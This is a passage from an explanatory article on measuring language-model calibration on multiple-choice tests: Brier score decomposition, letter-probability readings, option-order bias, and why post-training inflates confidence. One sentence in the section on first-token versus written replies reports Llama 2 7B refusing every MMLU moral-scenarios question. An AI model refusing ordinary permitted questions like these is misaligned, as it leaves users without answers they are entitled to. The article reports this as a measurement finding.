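The last term does not depend on $q$, so the expected score is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Clara has a 0.95 chance of being right on a question she knows and a 0.25 chance on a guess. Emma gives a probability of 0.67 in both cases, and her score is worse than Clara's (0.221 against 0.104), although they have the same ECE.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Lichtenstein and colleagues give the version for a single confidence per question. It sorts the answers into groups $B_m$, each containing all the answers with one particular confidence. With $a$ for the overall accuracy,

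$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

This follows from the previous formula. Within a group, the mean squared difference is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m))$. Averaging the squared gaps over the groups gives the reliability. The average of the remaining terms is $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of accuracy between the groups, and that variance is the resolution. The split is only approximate if a group contains different confidences, as the bins of a reliability diagram usually do.

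| Test-taker | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Ben | 0.4225 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.6100 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.1176 | 0.2211 | 0.1035 |
| David | 0.0784 | 0 | 0.2211 | 0.2995 |
| Emma | 0 | 0 | 0.2211 | 0.2211 |

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. It is the squared counterpart of ECE, and David's reliability of 0.0784 is the square of his ECE of 0.28. ECE's formula is older than its name. Lichtenstein and colleagues list a "mean absolute discrepancy score" with the same formula, which the psychologists Adams and Adams used in 1961.

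Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the groups. Clara is the only one of the five with any resolution, because her answers at 0.95 are right far more often than her answers at 0.25. Zhu and Ebert explain, in the context of verifying weather forecasts, that a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Recalibration can therefore make David as well calibrated as Emma, but it cannot give him Clara's resolution. His confidence is the same on every question, so no formula applied to it can identify which answers were guesses.

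The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy, which makes the Brier score on the chosen answer misleading when accuracies differ. Anna knows nothing, but her score of 0.188 is better than Emma's 0.221. Anna is usually wrong and expects to be, whereas Emma's mix of right and wrong answers is closer to even and so harder to predict. Lichtenstein and colleagues interpret the uncertainty term as a measure of knowledge only for two-option questions, where accuracy is normally at least 0.5. The term falls as accuracy rises above 0.5, but it increases with accuracy between 0.25 and 0.5.

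The original Brier score, which covers all the options, does not have this problem here. It sums the squared differences for the four options of each question, then averages over questions. Anna scores 0.75. If Emma divides her remaining 0.33 equally among the three options she did not choose, she scores 0.51 and now does better than Anna. A comparison between models of unequal accuracy should therefore use the score over all options or report the three parts separately.

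### The lowest possible confidence

The floor on top-option confidence is $1/K$ for a question with $K$ options, because the largest probability cannot be smaller than the average. An honest blind guesser therefore has a confidence of 0.50 with two options, 0.25 with four and 0.10 with ten. A confidence of 0.25 indicates no knowledge on a four-option question but is two and a half times chance on a ten-option question.

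The largest of four answer probabilities is always at least 0.25, so a model that guesses blindly can be calibrated or overconfident on average, but never underconfident. Even small random differences between the probabilities make it overconfident. Suppose a model has no relevant knowledge but gives the four letters probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, in an order unrelated to the right answer. It chooses the letter with probability 0.30 and is right 25% of the time, so its confidence is 0.05 too high. Slight overconfidence on very hard questions may therefore come only from taking the largest of four noisy numbers.

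On misleading questions, accuracy can fall below the floor on confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people choose Ireland, the group's accuracy is below 50%, but no one can give their chosen answer a confidence lower than 0.50, so perfect calibration is impossible. Similarly, a model that gets only 10% of a set of four-option trick questions right has an ECE of at least 0.15 on them, because its confidence in each chosen answer is at least 0.25.

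### Guesses with partial knowledge

A guess can also have confidence well above the floor. Suppose a model rules out two options and gives the four letters probabilities of 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02. Its top-option confidence is 0.48, almost twice the floor, but its answer is still a guess under the definition used here because the model doesn't favor either remaining option. That confidence is accurate if such answers are right 48% of the time.

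Another question might produce 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. The top-option confidence is the same, but the model now clearly favours one option. The two cases contribute identically to the top-option ECE, to AUROC and to the Brier score on the chosen answer, but the difference between the two largest probabilities is zero in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

The confidence of an honest guess on a four-option question therefore depends on how many options remain. It is 0.25 if all four remain, about 0.33 if three remain and close to 0.50 if two remain. A rule that counted only confidences near 0.25 as guesses would miss every guess the model made after eliminating an option.

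### Overconfidence in human quizzes

Psychologists have used quizzes to study the same question in people. In what Lichtenstein and colleagues call the half-range method, people answer questions with two options, such as "Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?" They choose an answer and then give the probability that it is right, from 50% to 100%. A probability of 50% means a pure guess.

People gave that answer too rarely. In one study, 40 members of the US armed forces answered 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and were substantially overconfident. British undergraduates and research staff in Oregon showed similar overconfidence. In another study, psychology students used personality-test results to judge whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. Their average confidence was 78%,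 and their accuracy was 70%.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to judge whether drawings were by European or Asian children, and to predict from charts whether share prices would be higher or lower three weeks later. Accuracy was close to pure guessing, at 53% for the drawings and 47% for the shares. The answers showed no sign of calibration, so high confidence did not indicate that someone was right.

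Difficulty had a large effect on calibration. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments by the same two researchers, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder tests, but not by enough, so they were overconfident on the hardest material and underconfident on the easiest. Training improves calibration only to a limited extent, according to the summary of the review's 1981 edition, which is reproduced in the Daily Speculations blog post *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

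Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe two studies in which people gave a probability to every option, much as a language model does. In a college exam with four options per question, 77% of the students' responses assigned all the probability to one option, and 98.7% of those were right. In a study of share-price forecasts with five options, only 40 of 7,896 responses expressed complete certainty, and 12 of those 40 were right.

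## How the way the answer letter is read changes the confidence

The imaginary test-takers each gave one confidence per question, but a language model's confidence depends on how a researcher reads it from the token probabilities. The table shows five ways of reading it for the question about the list of numbers from 25 to 100, whose right answer is 76. The probabilities are again invented.

| Reading | Answer | Confidence |
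|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the letter | 75 | 0.386 |
| Renormalised over the four letters | 75 | 0.644 |
| Two spellings of each letter added, then renormalised | 75 | 0.545 |
| Letter in the finished reply | 75 | 0.486 |
| Average over four orders of the options | 76 | 0.430 |

### Raw and renormalised probabilities

Suppose that after "Answer:" the four letters together hold 0.60 of the next-token probability. The raw probability of A is 0.386, and dividing it by 0.60 gives a renormalised probability of 0.644. Renormalising doesn't change which letter is most probable, so accuracy stays the same, but the ECE changes. If the model is right on half of such questions, it is overconfident by 0.144 using the renormalised probability and underconfident by 0.114 using the raw one. Raw confidence can also fall below 0.25, the minimum for renormalised confidence on four-option questions.

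AUROC may change as well, because the letters' total probability varies between questions and renormalising can therefore change how answers rank by confidence. If the top letter has a probability of 0.50 on a question where the letters total 0.55, renormalising raises it to 0.91. If it has 0.60 on a question where the letters total 1, it stays at 0.60. The first answer now ranks above the second, although its raw probability was lower.

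Whether renormalising is right depends on what the missing 0.40 stands for. If it belongs to replies that would eventually choose the letters in the same proportions, renormalising gives the correct figure. If most of it belongs to other ways of writing "B", the figure for A is too high. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that missing probability cannot affect the answer if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here that gap is 0.244, so the missing 0.40 could change the answer to B.

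Renormalising also hides how little probability the options hold. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, began by answering the quoted question instead. Its most probable first token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five numbers together had a median probability of about $10^{-15}$. Renormalising still produced ordinary-looking forecasts, but across three Qwen3 models they predicted a reader's success no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49. When the team began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62.

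The options in that experiment were numbers, but the same check works for letters. It involves adding up the options' probabilities before dividing by the total. Guo, Zhang and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning, but a low total doesn't always make the score useless. They also tested the true/false probability, which is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together received less than a billionth of the probability, but the renormalised score still had an AUROC of 0.66.

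### Which tokens count as the letter

A tokeniser often attaches a space to the word that follows it, so "D" and " D" are different tokens with separate probabilities. In Llama 3.1, for example, they are entries 35 and 423 of the vocabulary. The next token is usually a letter with its space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the bare letter if the prompt already includes the space.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two conventions on 15 open models and the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. The experiments renormalise over the four letters and use ten bins for the ECE. These are six of the models, with all figures in percent:

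| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |

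Accuracy was higher for all 15 models when the space and letter formed one token, and the ECE was lower for most. The best model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On one of five further tests, the same model's accuracy differed by more than 11 percentage points between the two tokenisations. The single token probably works better because these tokenisers normally encode the letter after "Answer:" with its space, as in " B", so the model has learned to predict that token there.

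The effect on guessing is clearest in GPT Neo, whose accuracy of about 24% means it is guessing under either convention. Its ECE is 12% with one convention and 4% with the other. Gemma 3 4B Instruct has an ECE of 20% with both, so the choice of token does not explain its miscalibration. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. With 14,042 questions and ten bins, chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of up to about 1.1%, so Llama 3.1 8B's 0.50% is indistinguishable from perfect calibration.

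The model may also assign probability to both spellings at the same position. In the example, suppose the bare letters hold 0.20 of the missing 0.40: 0.05 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.01 for D. Adding the two spellings gives 0.436 for A and 0.262 for B. The total across all four letters is 0.80, so the renormalised confidence in A is 0.545, which is 0.10 lower than when the bare letters were ignored.

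If the options have labels such as "(A)", the first token of every label may be the opening bracket. A program that scores only that token can't distinguish the options. Digits can cause the same problem. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, the tokeniser separated the space from the digit, so both conventions read the same token and gave the same ECE of 1.94%.

Newer models may be less sensitive to the space, at least in their choice of answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer questions on 240 reading passages, and the spellings with and without a space gave the same answer at least 96% of the time. The comparison did not cover confidence.

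### The first token and the written reply

Reading the answer from the first token assumes that the reply starts with the answer. In the example, the remaining 0.20 of the probability might belong to words that begin an explanation, such as "The". If three quarters of those replies end with B and the rest end with A, A gains 0.05 and B gains 0.15. The probability that a finished reply gives A is then 0.486, compared with 0.412 for B.

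Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter at the first token differs from the answer in the written reply. They gave MMLU questions to six chat models with the instruction to "only give a single letter", and used a trained classifier to identify the answer in each written reply.

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy of the reply | Accuracy of the first token |
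|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Written replies often began with a word such as "Sure" rather than a letter, and some were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each one. On opinion questions, the model's first-token answer differed from its written answer in up to 66% of cases. A sample answer in the prompt could also push the first token towards one letter. When the sample answer was "C", the first-token method selected C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the written replies were spread more evenly.

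Reading the answer letter from a later token helps only a little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 started its replies with a space and that Gemma 7B usually started with "Answer:", so they also tried the second or third token. Changing the order of the options still affected these readings more than the written replies. On MMLU, Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written reply. An ECE computed from those first tokens would mostly measure confidence in answers that differ from the model's written ones.

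These are all old models. On the reading passages, the three Qwen3 models' most probable letter matched their written answer every time Guo, Zhang and colleagues could identify one. But the most probable token can be a letter without being the model's answer. The same models put a letter first when they were prompted for a number. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C.

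Prefilling solves much of this. The researcher writes the start of the reply, such as "Answer:", and reads the probabilities for the next token, as *Mind the Gap* does for its instruction-tuned models. The model may not have chosen those opening words itself, so a letter's probability can differ from the share of free replies that give that letter. Putting the question inside a chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, can also change the ECE. If the model reasons in writing first, the letter's probability also depends on that reasoning.

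### Scoring the text of the options

A researcher can also ignore the letters and compute the probability of each option's text. For an option made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it is the product of the token probabilities, or in logarithms

$$\log P(\text{option}) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

An option's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.125, which is less than a single token with 0.3. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives the equivalent of 0.5 per token for the longer option, which now scores higher. Length normalisation can therefore change the answer, and the normalised values no longer sum to one, so they need another renormalisation before they can be used as confidences.

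A second problem is that different wordings of the same answer split its probability, as in the earlier "Washington" example. Suppose that a model answers the question about the list without seeing the options and gives "75" a probability of 0.40, "76" 0.35 and "seventy-six" 0.20. The most probable string is "75", even though the two wordings of the right answer, 76, have a total probability of 0.55. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) proposes reweighting each option by how probable its text already is in that kind of task. This may improve the ranking of the options, but the reweighted scores aren't probabilities of being right.

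*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared question formats using GPT-3.5 and Chinese medical questions. The study sampled several replies to each question and based the confidence on the average log probability of each reply's tokens. The ECE was 0.426 with four options, 0.304 for written answers and 0.276 for true-or-false questions. These figures are only weak evidence that multiple-choice answers are more overconfident, because the data set had 344 questions and the ECE used 100 bins, so chance could account for up to about 0.2 of each figure. The confidence also differs from a letter probability, so the 0.426 isn't comparable with the results in *Mind the Gap*.

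### Preference for particular letters

All of these readings treat the probability of "A" as confidence in the option labelled A. But a model may also give the letter A extra probability regardless of which option it labels. If this bias adds 1.5 to the logit of A, and the model has no information about the right answer, the logits of the four letters are 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. The model's confidence in A is 0.60, but it is right only 25% of the time if the right answers are spread evenly across the letters. A high probability on A can therefore come entirely from the label, and such a guess looks much like an answer based on partial knowledge.

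*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 models favoured particular answer letters. In one test, the researchers moved the right answer to every MMLU question to the same position. The accuracy of Llama 30B was 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the right answer at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). The favoured letter varied even between models trained on the same data.

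Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias towards certain answers came from their letters or their positions. They measured its accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies as the measure of bias. It was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format and 5.1 when the labels were shuffled, so that B might stand next to the first option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and asked for the option's text. The letters therefore caused most of the bias in this model. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not reduce the bias. Some other models still favoured certain positions without any labels.

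Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 newer and older open models on 12 multiple-choice tests. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order, separately from how unevenly the answers to those questions were spread across the letters. More accurate models flipped much less often (rank correlation of −0.95). Within a model, flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities. Letter preference therefore has the most influence when the model is close to guessing, which is when its confidence most needs to be accurate.

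Evidence on leading commercial models is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before shuffling and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were just as stable. But models that score this high can't have changed many answers, because when two answers to a question differ, at least one is wrong. GPT-5 could have changed its answer on at most 2.5% of the questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how shuffling affects its answers to questions it can't solve.

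*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to that situation because it has models choose among policies with no agreed right answer. Each run put the options in random order, so a model that ignored order would choose each position equally often. In two-option scenarios about arms control, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time over 6,704 runs, the Claude model 54.7% and the Gemini model 49.9%. In another set of two-option scenarios, none of the three showed a preference for either position. Modern models can therefore still favour a position when the content does not settle the choice, but how much they do so depends on the model and the questions.

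### Shuffling and averaging

The standard check is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average the probabilities of each option's content. Suppose that the preference for A adds 1.5 to its logit and that content alone would give 75, 76, 22 and 23 logits of 3.5, 4, 3 and 2. In the original order, this produces the familiar 5, 4, 3 and 2. Rotating the options gives the following:

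| Options at A, B, C, D | 75 | 76 | 22 | 23 | Letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 76, 22, 23 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | A |
| 23, 75, 76, 22 | 0.235 | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.235 | C |
| 22, 23, 75, 76 | 0.179 | 0.295 | 0.486 | 0.040 | A |
| 76, 22, 23, 75 | 0.108 | 0.802 | 0.066 | 0.024 | A |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.430 | 0.195 | 0.083 | |

The model chooses A in three of the four orders, but 76, the right answer, has the highest average probability across them. The confidence of 0.644 in 75 came largely from its label. If a model had the same label preference but no knowledge, every option would average exactly 0.25, which would show that it was guessing.

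Rotation takes four runs for a four-option question, and using every possible order takes 24. With ten options, the figures are 10 and 3,628,800. Zheng and colleagues propose a method called PriDe that needs fewer runs. It rotates the options of a small sample of questions, such as 5%, and estimates the letter preference by averaging the log probability of each letter over the rotations. For the other questions, it divides each letter's probability by that estimate and renormalises. With four options and a 5% sample, this averages about 1.15 runs per question. In the example, it would give 76 a probability of 0.474.

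That is higher than the 0.430 from averaging, even though both methods remove the same preference. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging over orders makes the probabilities of real models noticeably flatter. Averaging can therefore lower the measured overconfidence just by reducing every high confidence. An ECE computed on averaged probabilities reflects the averaging procedure as well as the model, and doesn't apply to someone who asks each question once.

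Fewer runs can leave part of the problem. One method multiplies each option's probability in the original order by its probability in the reverse order. In the example, this still selects 75, because 75 is labeled A in one of the two orders and 76 never is. Ok and colleagues found that this method removes about a third of the flips, but partly by selecting the same wrong option in every order. PriDe removed almost none of the flips and mainly made the distribution of letters more balanced. An answer that stays the same after shuffling therefore doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge.

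Shuffling also cannot remove clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models 400 legal questions with the question text hidden, and placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Accuracy averaged over the positions differed from single-order accuracy by at most 0.022, so reordering did not remove whatever the models picked up from the wording of the options. If a model gives the same option a high probability in every order, the letter did not cause it, but the model may have chosen the option for how it looks next to the others.

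### Access to the probabilities

All of these checks except shuffling need token probabilities. Outside researchers can always get these for open models, but for commercial models they depend on what is returned by the developer's API, the interface through which programs query the model. Access has varied between models and over time. Zheng and colleagues could not get probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but Li and colleagues used its token log probabilities in work they published the following year.

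*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer letters. It lists Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 as not offering this. Newer models have replaced all five models and may return different information. With only the top 20 tokens, a researcher can compare the listed letters but can't add up the probabilities of every spelling of each letter.

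If an API returns only text, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo and used the share of each letter. With 100 samples, the standard error for a true probability of 0.644 is about 0.05. That many samples also can't reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and repeating the process for four option orders takes 400 runs per question. The samples must come from the model's unmodified distribution, because lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even likelier and would inflate the confidence.

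*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, argues that for text-only APIs, shuffling is the only workable way to correct a model's preference among options. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. Shuffling shows whether an answer depends on the order of the options, but it doesn't recover the letter probabilities. *Mind the Gap* therefore covers only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and its calibration results may not hold for larger commercial models.

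## The same models before and after post-training

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by giving the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version, and reading the answer-letter probabilities the same way. The base models in these comparisons are usually well calibrated. The post-trained models tend to be more accurate, but their confidence often rises much more than their accuracy.

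### Base models on lettered questions

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their questions came from MMLU, BIG-Bench (a large collaborative collection of tasks), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

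The largest models were well calibrated on all of these. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none.

The large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for these models, and accuracy had no noticeable correlation with calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. A model that often answers wrongly can only be calibrated if its confidence is often low, so the letter probabilities of these base models must have been lower, on average, on material they often got wrong.

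The results depend on the format. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out the text of its chosen option, as BIG-Bench requires by default, than when it answered with a letter. It was also worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Kadavath and colleagues drew the solved examples at random from the test itself, so these may have helped more than a user's own examples would.

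Their charts and ECE figures also cover different predictions. The charts pool the probabilities of all the options in ten equal-count bins, but the ECE uses only the most likely option. This makes the ECE larger than it would be with all the options, so it can be higher than a curve close to the diagonal would suggest.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Log loss, the usual training loss, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. No real model achieves this, but calibration requires much less. If a model's confidence is systematically too high or too low, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment.

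Suppose a model answers a group of questions with confidence $p$ and gets a share $a$ of them right. Now multiply the odds of the chosen letter by a factor $s$, and keep the other letters in the same proportions to one another. The new confidence is

$$p_s = \frac{s\,p}{1 - p + s\,p}$$

and the part of the average loss that depends on $s$ is

$$L(s) = -a\ln p_s - (1-a)\ln(1-p_s)$$

At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this loss is

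$$L'(1) = p - a$$

The slope equals the model's confidence minus its accuracy, so a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly larger $s$ lowers it if the model is underconfident.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering that confidence to 60% would reduce the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss.

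Kalai and colleagues derive a weaker version of the result by multiplying the probability of every text above a single threshold by $s$. The size of the slope is then the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the real training text that does. A model can pass this check at one threshold and still have a large ECE.

Neither proof shows that training removes these errors. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no error that a model could easily learn to correct, and the existing proofs cover only weaker forms of that assumption. The assumption is most plausible for lettered questions, because a model computes the probabilities of all four answers in one step. With a free-text answer, the probabilities of the first word would already have to reflect how likely each final answer is.

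A model that is calibrated on its training text may also be miscalibrated on a particular test. It could be overconfident about law and underconfident about history, with the errors canceling at every level of confidence. No adjustment based on confidence alone would then lower the loss, but the model would still be overconfident on a test made up only of law questions. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore need their assumption to hold for each test separately. They consider this plausible if similar questions make up a reasonable share of the training text.

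The argument applies only to log loss, so it gives no reason to expect a model trained to earn reward to be either calibrated or miscalibrated.

Experiments with open-ended questions support the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and those were typically overconfident.

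The team found no significant effect of size among these base models, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. Small models may have more trouble with lettered options than with plain questions, but the two studies also used different models and measures of confidence.

### GPT-4's two calibration plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same subset of MMLU. It describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The ECE values commonly quoted for the report's two calibration plots are 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

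According to the caption, the bins cover the model's confidence in each of the four options, so these figures are all-option ECE. When the error comes from overconfidence in the chosen letter, the all-option ECE on a four-option test is about half the top-option ECE. An all-option ECE of 0.074 would then mean a top-option ECE of about 0.15.

Post-training probably did not make GPT-4 less accurate. OpenAI also tested the base and post-trained models on multiple-choice exams, and they did equally well on average. Calibration error more likely rose because the model's confidence increased without a matching increase in accuracy.

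The post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI withheld further details, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training harmed calibration.

### Six open models and the chat template

Some developers of open models release both the base model and the post-trained one, so outsiders can compare the two. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU. They read the letter probabilities under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template, where the model's turn began with "Answer:".

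The last column of the table gives one minus the accuracy with the template. This would be the top-option ECE of a model that was equally accurate but completely certain of every answer.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
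| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Mean | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

With identical prompts, instruction tuning raised the mean ECE from about 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template raised it to 0.22. The chat format accounts for about a sixth of the total increase, so it cannot be the main cause. Some of that sixth may come from the wording, because the chat prompt also phrases the instruction differently.

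The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3 4B's error rose from one of the lowest among the base models to 0.240 after tuning, and the template made almost no further difference. Llama 3.1 70B's error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, and then to 0.109 with the template.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but their values look like ECE for the top option alone. They report 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B with its template, at an accuracy of 58.1%. If the model were completely certain of every answer, that accuracy would give an ECE of 0.419 for the top option but only about 0.21 across all options. *Mind the Gap* reports about 0.20 for the same tuned model at nearly the same accuracy, which is what pooling all the options would produce.

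If these are top-option errors, the tuned models' confidence can reveal little about guessing. Qwen3 4B with its template has an accuracy of 73% and an ECE of 0.242, so its mean confidence is about 0.97 if the error is all overconfidence. With a mean that high, at most about 6% of its answers can have a confidence below 0.5. Since 27% of its answers are wrong, most of the wrong ones must have a confidence above 0.5.

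The last column also suggests that the developer matters more than the size of the model. With the template, the two Llama models have a little over half the error of an always-certain model, the Qwen models have 80% to 90%, and the Gemma models have nearly all of it. Within each family the two models have similar results, although the larger has roughly seven to nine times as many parameters. Three families are too few for a firm conclusion, but Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar with open-ended questions. Among overconfident models, they saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that accuracy limits how large the error can be.

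The test was probably small. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report, 15 are multiples of 1/285 (62.81%, for example, is 179/285), which would fit a sample of five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.08 by chance. Most of the base models' errors fall within that range, as does Llama 3.1 70B's increase from 0.057 to 0.080. Chance cannot explain the much larger increases for Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models.

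### Why post-training raises confidence

Training for reward does not push a model towards calibration as log loss does. Suppose the four letters have chances of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 of being right, and a model gets one point for each right answer. If it picks letters at random with those probabilities, it averages 0.48 points, the sum of their squares. If it always picks the first letter, it averages 0.644 points. Training that maximises the score therefore pushes the probability of the first letter towards 1, even though that letter is wrong more than a third of the time. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect but does not restore calibration.

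Kadavath and colleagues expected this problem, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that receive the most reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a related explanation by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who use the term "preference collapse" for when a model learns to produce the answer people prefer and assigns less probability to alternatives that might also be correct.

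Nakkiran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the training objective affects calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning applies the same log loss as pretraining to example conversations, while DPO raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Differences in pretraining cannot explain the result, since all three came from the same base model. But the study measured confidence from sampled sentences, not answer letters, and the two fine-tuned versions also differed in their training data.

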